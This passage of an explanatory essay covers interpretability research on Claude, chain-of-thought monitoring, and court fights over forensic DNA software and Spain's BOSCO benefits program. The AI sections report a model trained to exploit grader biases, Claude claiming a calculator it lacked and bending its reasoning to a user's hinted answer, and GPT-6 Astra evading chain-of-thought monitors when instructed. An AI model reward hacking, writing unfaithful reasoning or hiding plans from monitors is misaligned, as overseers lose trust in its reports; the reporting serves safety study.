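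A language model's code can even give readers the wrong idea of how the model works. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets. When it had written a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Across 25 poems, the researchers activated the feature for a different word at that point, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They had expected Claude to improvise until it reached the last word, as one might expect of a program that produces one token at a time.

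### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate rests on their own judgement of their results. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and write that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A customer who complains about a particular answer needs an explanation for that specific prompt, and the method may not provide one.

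Attention accounts for much of the gap. The replacement model copies the original's attention on each prompt without explaining it, so a graph can show what Claude did with a piece of information but not why it used that piece. A graph of active features also doesn't show why other features stayed inactive. In one test, Claude began to answer a harmful request, then stopped and refused. The graph explained the words Claude wrote but not why it hadn't refused sooner, so the researchers had to form a separate hypothesis and test it by intervention. Every graph also contains error nodes, which represent the difference between the replacement model and the original and have no interpretation.

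The method has found some causes that an ordinary user would be unlikely to guess. In an earlier experiment, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that graded its answers. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed two causes, a direct link from recipes to chocolate that training had created and a weaker, general tendency to please the grader. Suppressing the weaker cause was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables". But the researchers already knew what was wrong with this model, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation in a model that nobody had deliberately tampered with.

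Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that this research may be misguided, because the workings of so large a model may not compress into anything a person can understand. The addition example shows that some answers do have a short explanation, but the objection is hard to dismiss for most answers. Lindsey and colleagues themselves write that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Deep Blue's quiet moves presented the same difficulty.

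### Words a model is ready to produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to do so. They did this instead of tracing every step of the model's computation.

The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, which here measure how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in a middle layer changes slightly. The researchers calculated these rates for the current token and later ones, and averaged them over a thousand prompts. For each layer, they used the average to convert the network's current numbers into a ranked list of words.

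To see why the averaging matters, suppose that in three texts, strengthening a pattern of numbers by one unit changes the score for "Texas" by 3, 1 and 2. The average is 2, so the pattern generally makes the model more likely to mention Texas. For another pattern, the changes are 5, −4 and −1. Strengthening this pattern raises the score sharply in the first text, but the average change is zero, so the lens does not associate the pattern with the word.

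When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens meanwhile produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model that developers had trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick", the kind of words an auditor would want to see.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space and compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that information is consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. For example, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled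 simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

The lens can explain only part of what the model does, since most of it takes place outside the J-space. The lens is of little use in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output, a list of words, is easier to read than an attribution graph but contains less information. During the sum 36 + 59, a list with "95" near the top would show that the model had reached the answer, but not that it had combined the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

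Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of the commentaries collected in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, and that the Anthropic team developed its paper partly in response. That is closer scrutiny than most papers get before publication, but Anthropic invited the commentators, and they depended on the company for measurements of Claude.

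The measurements are easier to check on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one, and Neuronpedia offers readings for others. Hugging Face says the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on that question, and the lens's ability to help explain an answer doesn't depend on it.

### Written reasoning is not a trace

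Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text looks like the explanation a user wants because it is in ordinary language, is usually short enough to follow, and appears to have been written while the model was solving the problem.

The text a model writes plays a part in its computation because the program feeds each token back in. The model can use this text as a person uses scratch paper, and may have to for long problems. But the text records only the tokens produced. A model of Qwen's size performs about 54 billion operations for each token, and the text may omit or misdescribe what those operations computed.

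Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it was. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the third case, Claude had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user mentioned working out the answer by hand and getting 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but according to the graph it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. The actual value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

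In the third case, Claude's written reasoning looks like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer. The researchers tested their account by changing the suggested answer, and Claude's reasoning arrived at the new one each time. In the square-root problem, it kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run a test like this without the weights. It can show that the written steps depend on the hint, but finding out how requires examining the model's internals.

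Developers also have people or other programs read a model's written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. This can work even if the text is incomplete, as long as a model planning something harmful usually writes some of the plan down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack, the more detailed model card describes the change as "a substantial decrease".

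The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, if a model can choose what to put in its written reasoning, that reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

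Future model designs could make the problem worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. In microgpt, this would mean adding a line of code to repeat the second and third steps. It would add no weights, but the model would do more of its work between written tokens. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

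## DNA-analysis software examined in criminal trials

Police found two guns hidden in socks in the Bronx apartment of Kevin Johnson's ex-girlfriend, where he was staying. New York City's crime laboratory analysed the DNA on both guns with its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, FST gave a result of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. People had written the program's rules, but the laboratory did not let outsiders read them. In 2016 a federal judge made the laboratory show the code to Johnson's defence, whose expert found a step that the laboratory had never disclosed.

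### What the numbers measure

Forensic laboratories examine DNA at particular places, called loci, where people tend to differ. The variants at a locus are called alleles, and everyone has two of them, one from each parent. If only one person left DNA on an object, an analyst can identify the alleles and compare them with a suspect's.

A gun that several people have handled is much harder. Their alleles overlap, and nobody can be sure how many people touched it. The test may miss an allele that is present, which is called drop-out, or pick one up from stray DNA, which is called drop-in. Probabilistic genotyping programs deal with such mixtures by calculating a likelihood ratio:

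probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if he did not

Take an invented case in which a knife carries DNA from a victim and one other person. At one locus the test detects alleles 12, 14 and 16. The victim has 12 and 14, so the other person must have supplied the 16. The suspect has 14 and 16. If he was the other person, the test should detect exactly these three alleles, so the probability on the top line is 1 (ignoring drop-out and drop-in). If he wasn't, somebody else had one of three pairs. Suppose that each of these alleles makes up a tenth of all the alleles in the population:

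| The other person's alleles | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 12 and 16 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 14 and 16 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Total | 0.05 |

The 2 is there because either parent could have passed on either allele. The ratio at this locus is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci together. For example, a second locus might give 10. At a third, the suspect has a rare allele that the test did not detect, so he could have contributed only if that allele dropped out. This counts heavily in his favour, with a ratio of 0.02. The result is 20 × 10 × 0.02, or 4. A ratio below 1 supports the defence. The New York laboratory described a ratio between 1 and 10 as limited support for the prosecution's hypothesis, one between 100 and 1,000 as strong support, and anything higher as very strong.

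The ratio of 156 for one gun means that the test results were 156 times more probable if Johnson had contributed DNA than if he hadn't. People often misread these numbers. ProPublica reported that the DNA on the gun was 156 times "more likely than not" to contain his genetic material. Suppose that, before the test, each of 1,000 people was equally likely to have left the DNA. A ratio of 156 for one of them would raise the chance that he did from 0.1 per cent to only about 14 per cent. A ratio of 66 million would make it nearly certain.

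### The step that nobody disclosed

The laboratory belonged to the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner. To get state approval for FST, it tested the program on 439 DNA mixtures from known contributors. It began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, changed the code, and brought it back in June. The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved the program.

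For years the laboratory opposed every request from defence lawyers to see the code of FST, its DNA-analysis software. ProPublica reports that, by the laboratory's own count, it used FST in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2017. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the code was relevant evidence, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. She ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence but forbade the lawyers and experts to discuss or share it.

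Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio, read the code for Johnson's defence. He found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, print in full. Adams is one of the paper's co-authors. In outline, the program did this:

```
at each locus, add up the population frequencies of all the alleles detected
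if the total is 0.97 or more in any of four population groups, remove the locus
calculate the likelihood ratio from the loci that remain
```

The frequencies of different alleles at one locus should never add up to more than 1, but in FST they sometimes did. Contamination could cause this, as could the minimum frequency the program assigned to very rare alleles. The laboratory dealt with this by discarding any locus whose total came close to 1, without telling the user.

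If a mixture contains nearly every common allele, most people will fit it, so discarding such a locus loses little information about them. But it can lose a lot of information about a person with a rare allele that the test did not find, as at the third locus in the knife example. If the program removes that locus, the ratio rises from 4 to 200, and the laboratory's description of the evidence changes from "limited" to "strong".

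Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* states that the function conflicted with the method the laboratory had described in testimony and in peer-reviewed publications. An assistant director of the laboratory said in a 2017 affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and that the laboratory therefore had not needed to report it. That claim is hard to accept, because the published method used all 15 loci and the program sometimes used fewer.

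In the unredacted part of his affidavit, Adams wrote that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017). The public could not check his claims while the judge's order kept the code secret. In September 2017, ProPublica asked her to lift the order. She did so the following month, and ProPublica posted the code online.

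### What the finding proved

Matthews and colleagues then became the first outsiders to run FST on the laboratory's own 439 mixtures, once with the function switched on and once with it off. The program discarded data from 104 of them, nearly a quarter.

The effect on the results was much smaller. The researchers made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and people who had contributed to them, and the laboratory's verbal description of the evidence changed in 36. In three of those 36, the function made FST wrongly favor the conclusion that a real contributor had not contributed.

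They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. They counted five results that changed from clearing an innocent person to implicating one (a ratio above 1). Their table shows five changes in the opposite direction, though the text gives four. By the table's figures, FST implicated 23 innocent people both with and without the function. But the function made some of these errors more serious, raising the number with at least "moderate" support for the prosecution from five to nine.

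Matthews and colleagues conclude from a plot that the function skewed results against innocent people. The plot shows all four ratios that FST calculates for each comparison, one for each population group, but the laboratory reported only the lowest. The paper's table of those reported results is less one-sided, with 73 descriptions moving in the innocent person's favour and 43 moving against. So the evidence is strong that FST discarded data and that this could hurt a defendant, but weaker that it usually did. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory had set out to disadvantage the defence.

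None of this shows how the function affected either of Johnson's results. It may have removed several loci from the calculation for one gun and none from the other. To find out, someone would have to run FST on the alleles the laboratory detected on each gun, once with the function and once without it. The same is true of the roughly 1,350 other cases. A defendant whose result had changed could not have known, because FST's report did not mention the missing loci.

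A court can still reject a program without deciding how large its error was in a particular case. In a later appeal, *State of New Jersey v. Rochat*, the judges overturned a man's convictions because the prosecution had not shown that scientists generally accepted FST, according to Midpage's summary.

### The fight over TrueAllele

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main source of two samples from the mask. The samples from the revolver were too poor for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the gun.

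His lawyers asked for the source code, and Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, explained why they didn't need it. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code in MATLAB, a language for mathematical programming. Perlin wrote that a few dozen lines of such dense code could take hours to decipher. He estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the whole program, which works out to 2,000 hours of reading a year.

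Perlin wanted to keep the code secret, so he had a reason to make the job sound hopeless. His figure also assumes that one person reads every line, whereas ten people sharing the work could finish in under a year. Still, the figure isn't absurd, and as Creel warned, even a complete reading might not reveal how the steps interact.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey used the estimate against the side that had offered it. The company had proposed to let a defence expert inspect the code on a stand-alone computer, under supervision and with only handwritten notes. It also wanted the expert to accept an automatic penalty of a million dollars for any breach. The judges reasoned that if the code would take more than eight years to read, an inspection with pen and paper could not be adequate. Adams, who was the defence's expert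 here too, wanted to run and test the program as well as inspect its code.

The court ordered access mainly because a program may carry out a sound scientific method incorrectly. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president had recommended that independent evaluators check both the method and the program. Thirty-six studies had tested TrueAllele's results, but none had checked whether the code carried out the method correctly. Seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. One organisation that supported Pickett added that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than all the studies.

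The judges also thought likelihood ratios were unusually hard to verify. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with the alcohol in a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, because it depends on assumptions about things like drop-out. Two programs with different assumptions may reasonably give different ratios for the same mixture.

Eighteen courts had already refused to order an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those decisions, because many had relied on each other, and ultimately on Perlin's testimony and studies. The judges relied instead on FST and on a 2008 case in which New Jersey's highest court had made a breathalyser company disclose its code and reviewers had found significant errors.

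The court ordered the state to disclose the code, under a protective order that would keep it from competitors, along with test records, bug reports and the history of changes. The history may matter as much as the code, because someone who knew that FST had gone offline in April 2011 and come back with changes in June would have known to examine those changes first.

The ruling concerned only whether the defence could examine TrueAllele's source code. The judges did not find that the program had a fault, and they were careful not to suggest that errors in other programs proved it had one.

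### The case for testing instead

Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider within two weeks. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) quotes their complaint that the opinion "relied on incorrect information". The complaint has some merit on one point. The opinion begins by describing how analysts found errors in STRmix, a rival program, after a court forced its makers to reveal the code, but later acknowledges that testing had revealed the errors first. STRmix (2021) also publicly objected to what several of the briefs had claimed about it. STRmix is therefore a poor example of code review finding faults that validation had missed, though FST remains a good one.

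Laboratories can test the program without reading its code by running it on DNA mixtures of known composition, as the New York laboratory did, and counting its mistakes. Guidelines for American DNA laboratories require these tests but don't require anyone to read the code. The case for testing is strong because jurors need to know how often the program is wrong, and tests measure that directly. Someone who found untidy functions in the code could not tell whether they had ever affected a result.

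Testing can also answer part of the court's objection that a likelihood ratio has no true value, because it can reveal exaggerated ratios without requiring a true value for any single case. If a program's ratios are right, any result with a ratio of 1,000 or more is at least 1,000 times less probable for a non-contributor than for a contributor. A non-contributor therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting such a ratio. An examiner can compare a mixture with many people who did not contribute to it, and if ratios above 1,000 turn up more often than that, the program is exaggerating.

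Checking ratios by simple counting works less well when the ratios are enormous. An examiner would need many times 66 million comparisons to check whether a ratio of 66 million is an exaggeration, but Matthews and colleagues made 28,000.

Later courts have mostly favoured testing. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025), the prosecution relied on STRmix in its case against a man accused of murdering four people in 2018. The judge admitted the evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. He noted that the defence's computer scientists called a full review essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. On possible bias in using the program, he said, "If STRmix works (reliably), then it works." In its brief, the prosecution accused one of the experts of misrepresenting STRmix's errors in both this case and Pickett's.

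The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave TrueAllele a larger victory in March 2026, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). By then the software had undergone 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. The National Law Review reports that its false-positive rate was 0.005 per cent, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for human analysts, and that five unrelated programs had produced a similar ratio. Agreement among five programs is good evidence against a coding error in one of them, because separate teams seldom make the same mistake, but it is weaker evidence against a wrong assumption that all five share.

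Anderson wanted the code so that his own experts could test the program, but the judges rejected his argument. According to FindLaw, they emphasised that the law does not demand perfect science. Cybergenetics claims in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that higher courts have upheld TrueAllele's reliability in all nine appeals on the subject. Pickett's appeal doesn't contradict this, since it was about access to the code.

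Accounts differ on how secret the code has been. Murphy (2024) writes that only one other individual had ever been shown it. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* reports that Anderson's lawyers acknowledged that Cybergenetics had let defence experts review it. If so, what the reviewers could do matters more than the number of reviews. An expert who may only read the code on a screen and take notes by hand can't test much of it.

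FST shows that source code can need reading even when the software's error rate is low. The laboratory's validation study had reported that FST implicated the wrong person in 0.03 per cent of comparisons. In the affected mixtures that Matthews and colleagues chose, the rate was 0.08 per cent whether the undisclosed function was on or off, so the rate alone could not have revealed the function. The record suggests that the laboratory added the function after its validation study, in which case that study could not have tested it.

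The code shows that FST removes a locus at 0.97. The tests showed that this happens in a quarter of the laboratory's mixtures and rarely changes the description of the evidence, neither of which Adams could have learned by reading the code.

### Why a reader could find the fault

Adams needed to find out only whether FST did what the laboratory had told courts and journals it did. The laboratory's published description served as a specification, an account of what the program was supposed to do. That description included every locus, but the code left some out. Adams could establish this without understanding the whole program or predicting any of its results.

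The relevant code was also fairly easy to read. The function had a descriptive name, and a comment above it explained that it removed alleles from the calculation if their frequencies summed to more than 0.97. The step had been hidden only because the laboratory kept the code secret. KataGo's weights contain no such comment explaining why it misjudges rings.

People can still misdescribe published code. The Appellate Division quotes an article that describes the function as removing a row from FST's table of population groups. The published function reads that table but removes a locus. The mistake did not affect the court's argument, and anyone can correct it because the code is public.

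A single departure from the specification is enough to show that a program doesn't match it, but showing that a program does match is far harder because a fault may be in lines nobody has read yet. Perlin's estimate that reading TrueAllele's code would take eight and a half years would matter for this second task. A formal proof like seL4's could cover the whole program, but it would first need a specification exact enough to prove things about, and the papers on FST were not written for that purpose.

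A program can also match its specification and still mislead a jury. Matthews and colleagues note that most of these programs assume that the contributors to a mixture are unrelated and belong to the same ethnic group. In an investigation of an assault by a group of Hasidic men, this assumption raised doubts about whether such software could distinguish between people in a community whose members are more genetically alike. Someone reading the source code would find no coding error, because the objection is to the specification, which the code would be following as its designers intended.

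Comparing code with its specification is also useful outside criminal trials. For example, BOSCO, the Spanish program that checks claims for electricity discounts, is supposed to apply rules the government has published.

### AI as the reader

Perlin based his estimate on a human reader. Language models read far faster and do not get bored, so a program's length may no longer matter much.

There is good evidence that AI models can find faults that people have missed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. An attacker could have used the bug to crash a computer remotely. The faulty code had been public all that time, so publishing it had not been enough to expose the bug. Anthropic sells its models and so had an incentive to publicise the discovery,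 but a bug like this is easy to confirm by testing whether it crashes a computer.

FST ran without crashing, and each line did what its programmer intended, but one function contradicted the laboratory's papers and testimony. An AI model given only the code might have listed that function as one of hundreds of design choices. Given the papers and testimony too, it would probably have found the contradiction, because a comment in the code plainly describes the step. An expert would then have had to check the claim and defend it in court, which takes much less time than finding the contradiction.

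A language model can't help review code that the owner keeps secret. The terms Cybergenetics offered Pickett's expert would have made it practically impossible to use one, since he could not have connected to the internet or copied the code to another machine. Such restrictions are harder to justify when a model can process 170,000 lines in a day. In 2021 a company could argue that the code was too long for anyone to review properly, but that argument is now weak.

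AI also produces code much faster than people can read it. In an example from July 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language, and one person reading at Perlin's rate would need about 27 years to get through it. Much of Bun is presumably easier to read than TrueAllele's mathematics, but even someone reading a hundred times faster would need more than three months.

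The old program serves as the specification for a rewrite, so a tester can check the rewrite by giving both versions the same input and comparing the outputs, without reading the code of either. But this tests only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and validation studies have the same weakness. If a rewrite of FST had included CheckFrequencyForRemoval, it would have passed every comparison with the old version, because both would have dropped the same loci.

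### Finding a fault and explaining a result

Adams's review gave Johnson's lawyers a reason to distrust FST, but it did not explain why the program calculated a likelihood ratio of 66 million for one gun and 156 for the other. A review that found no faults would not have explained the difference either.

For FST, such an explanation could be quite short. The program multiplies at most 15 ratios, one for each locus, to get the final number, and an expert with the records of the run could list them in a table. With 15 loci, an average ratio of about 3.3 gives a result of roughly 60 million, and a result of 156 needs an average of only 1.4. The table would show which loci counted most heavily against Johnson, whether any counted in his favour, and whether the program had left any out. A juror could follow it about as easily as the second bank's table of weights, though an expert would need to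 explain how each ratio was calculated, including the allowances for drop-out and drop-in.

TrueAllele's results are harder to explain because it relies on simulations. Pickett's lawyers argued that it was likely to give very different ratios for the same sample in repeated tests. If it does, an expert would need a record of the particular run to explain the number the jury heard, and would also have to tell the jury what the other runs gave.

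## BOSCO, the Spanish program that checks claims for electricity discounts

Low-income households in Spain can get an electricity discount called the bono social. Since November 2017, government software called BOSCO has checked whether applicants qualify. Its rules come from published legislation, and anyone with a pocket calculator can apply them in a few minutes. The government still refused to release the source code, and the foundation Civio spent seven years seeking it before Spain's Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour.

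Applicants send a form to their electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks these against government databases and displays whether the applicant meets the requirements, or reports that it could not complete the check. The supplier has to follow the result but cannot see all the data behind it. In its ruling on Civio's request, the Supreme Court noted that BOSCO gives no reasons for its answer (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025).

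### One family's application

The basic income limit is 1.5 times the IPREM, an index that the Spanish government uses to set benefits, with an adjustment for the size of the household, according to Infobae's *El Supremo avala orden sobre bono social y reconoce derecho de empresas* (2026). The index stands at 8,400 euros a year. Leaving out some formal conditions, such as that the discount applies only to the applicant's main home, the rules are roughly these:

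```
if the applicant has a large-family certificate, approve
if everyone with an income has a minimum retirement or disability pension, approve
if the applicant receives the minimum living income, a state benefit, approve
start with 1.5; add 0.3 for each further adult and 0.5 for each child
add 1 for a special circumstance, such as a recognised disability
multiply the total by 8,400 euros
if the household's income is above the result, refuse; otherwise, approve
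```

This is a summary of the regulations, not BOSCO's code. Suppose that a couple with one child have an income of 22,000 euros a year and that none of the first three lines applies to them. Their total is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 2.3, which gives a limit of 19,320 euros, so they don't qualify. Small changes in the family would alter the answer:

| Household | Calculation | Income limit (euros) | Result at 22,000 euros |
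|---|---|---|---|
| Two adults, one child | 2.3 × 8,400 | 19,320 | Refused |
| Two adults, two children | 2.8 × 8,400 | 23,520 | Approved |
| Two adults, one child, one of them disabled | 3.3 × 8,400 | 27,720 | Approved |
| Two adults, three children, large-family certificate | Not needed | None | Approved |

MITECO, the ministry that runs BOSCO, lists the same 27,720 euros in its *Preguntas frecuentes* (frequently asked questions). Applicants must meet stricter limits to get a larger discount. According to the Supreme Court, the smaller discount is 35 per cent and the larger one is 50 per cent.

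The couple could understand a one-sentence explanation that their income is 2,680 euros above the limit for two adults and one child, but BOSCO doesn't provide one.

### How Civio found the errors

The government changed the rules in 2017, and people who already had the discount had to reapply by 8 October 2018. Many found the process confusing. In June 2018 Civio and the competition regulator, the CNMC, launched an online calculator where people could enter details about their household, check whether they qualified and get help applying (CNMC, 2018). Civio later estimated that it had helped more than 300,000 people.

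Applicants then began to report refusals that did not match the calculator's answers. Civio had written the calculator from the same regulations as BOSCO, though it had not set out to audit the program. A well-known way to find errors is to have two teams write programs from the same rules, run the same cases through both and investigate every disagreement. The cosmologists who compared CLASS with CAMB found coding errors this way.

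Suppose a widow lives alone on 11,000 euros a year, most of it from a widow's pension. She doesn't qualify under the second line of the rules, which covers retirement and disability pensions, but she does qualify on income because the limit for one person is 12,600 euros. A program that stopped after the pension rule and never checked her income would wrongly refuse her. The calculator would approve her, and the different results would give someone a reason to investigate.

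When the two programs give different results, someone has to work through the case using the regulations to find out which is wrong. The results may also differ because people type their income into a calculator from memory, while BOSCO uses official records. And if both programs contain the same legal error, they will give the same wrong answer.

Civio reported errors to the government during 2018. In September, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the country's Transparency Council. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code.

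The ministry released a functional analysis, which described what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each. Civio could compare both documents with the regulations, and later in 2019 it announced that BOSCO was refusing eligible people. In court, it said that BOSCO refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. The calculator, the applicants' reports and the ministry's two documents had exposed these errors before anyone outside the government had seen the source code.

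In 2021, the first judge to hear the case rejected the claim of errors. He reasoned that the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. He added that when the program could not complete a calculation, the applicant had to send more paperwork, and that this was not a refusal.

Neither reason is convincing. A program may differ from its description, as New York's Forensic Statistical Tool did. The ministerial order that the Supreme Court quotes requires a supplier to reject an application if BOSCO cannot complete the check, though that wording may not date back to 2018, because the government has amended the order since. Civio also writes, in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), that it worked with the government to fix some of the errors, which suggests that officials accepted that the errors existed.

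It is much less clear how many people the errors affected. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports over half a million refusals but attributes only some of them to BOSCO. Many of the refused applicants presumably earned too much. By AlgorithmWatch's figures, the discount was then worth 85 euros a year to someone earning less than 940 euros a month and 137 euros to someone earning less than 470, so few people would go to court over it.

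### What the code could still add

The calculator and the ministry's documents can expose some faults more easily than others. Here are four that could each lead BOSCO to refuse an eligible family:

| Fault | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The functional analysis counts a child as 0.3 instead of 0.5 | Comparing the analysis with the regulations |
| The analysis is right, but a programmer typed 0.3 | Reading the code, or testing the right household |
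| The tax records contain the wrong income | The data BOSCO used in that run |
| The supplier's clerk left out the child | The data the clerk entered |

The programmer's mistake would be hard to find without reading the code. It would lower the limit for a couple with one child from 19,320 to 17,640 euros, so BOSCO would give such families a wrong answer only if their income fell between those figures. A tester who tried 15,000 and 22,000 euros would miss it. Someone reading the code would only have to find the number 0.3 on the line about children.

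Civio asked for the code "currently in production", which is the right version for checking whether BOSCO treats people correctly now. To explain a refusal from 2018, a reader would need the applicant's data and the code as it stood then, because both the rules and the program may have changed since.

### The state's reasons for secrecy

The state's lawyers had a better case than Civio suggested by calling their evidence "bizarre". They argued first that nobody needs the code to know the rules, which are in the regulations. An applicant can challenge a refusal by proving that she meets the published requirements, without proving that the program malfunctioned. On this view, BOSCO is only a tool, and courts can judge the decision without examining the program.

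A widow who knows the regulations could use her pension statement and the income limit to show that BOSCO's refusal was wrong, without learning why BOSCO made it. But she first has to suspect a mistake, and a refusal with no explanation gives her little reason to. An applicant who assumes that the computer is right will pay the full price for electricity.

The security argument relied on a report by the official in charge of BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could search the code for a weakness unknown to the system's operators. BOSCO connects to tax and social security records and handles information about disability and about victims of gender violence and terrorism. The National Cryptologic Centre advised that releasing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. Two courts accepted this evidence, and the second pointed out that Civio could have offered expert evidence against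 it.

The state also claimed copyright in BOSCO. Civio replied that legislation has no copyright in Spain, and that BOSCO's code was in effect legislation translated into a formula and applied to each applicant.

As a fallback, Civio asked for only the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the code included the legal requirements. This part would not need to include passwords or connections to other databases. The state answered that its objections covered the entire program and that Civio had not identified any part that was safe to release. But Civio could hardly identify such a part without seeing the code. Civio argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that the law requires the government to consider partial release and to justify refusing it.

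### What the Supreme Court decided

The judges sided with the state on some points. They held that BOSCO is a computer program, not a regulation, so copyright protects its code. Civio had conceded this at the hearing. The judges also let the state rely on objections that the Transparency Council had rejected or never considered.

In granting access, the Supreme Court started from the Spanish constitution, which gives citizens a right of access to government records. The right can be limited for reasons that include public security and intellectual property, but the 2013 transparency law requires any limit to be justified and proportionate in the particular case. The court therefore weighed copyright against the public interest, and found that the mere risk of somebody using the code without permission was not enough to keep it secret.

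Against this, the judges gave heavy weight to several facts about BOSCO. The program decides automatically, without giving reasons, whether people in need receive a social right. The judges cited a 2024 decision in which the Spanish data protection agency had classed BOSCO as an automated decision under EU law, not merely a lookup tool. According to Civio, they also wrote of a "multiplier effect", because an error in the program can deny the discount to thousands of people, whereas a clerk's mistake affects one applicant.

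The judges accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but wrote that designers can generally foresee these and strengthen the system against them. Civio reports that they criticised the lower courts for taking the technical reports at face value. If the general danger of releasing code were enough to justify withholding it, no one could ever obtain the code of any government program. The judges added that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses, as it had with Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app.

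The judges' point about scrutiny is a good answer to an argument that would apply equally to every program, though they called their own point hypothetical too. Neither argument shows whether BOSCO's code contains a weakness that an attacker could use. An independent security review could look for one before the release. Such a review has become more important since the state's experts wrote their reports, because AI models can now find old bugs in published code, as Claude Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD. Both attackers and the ministry can use such models.

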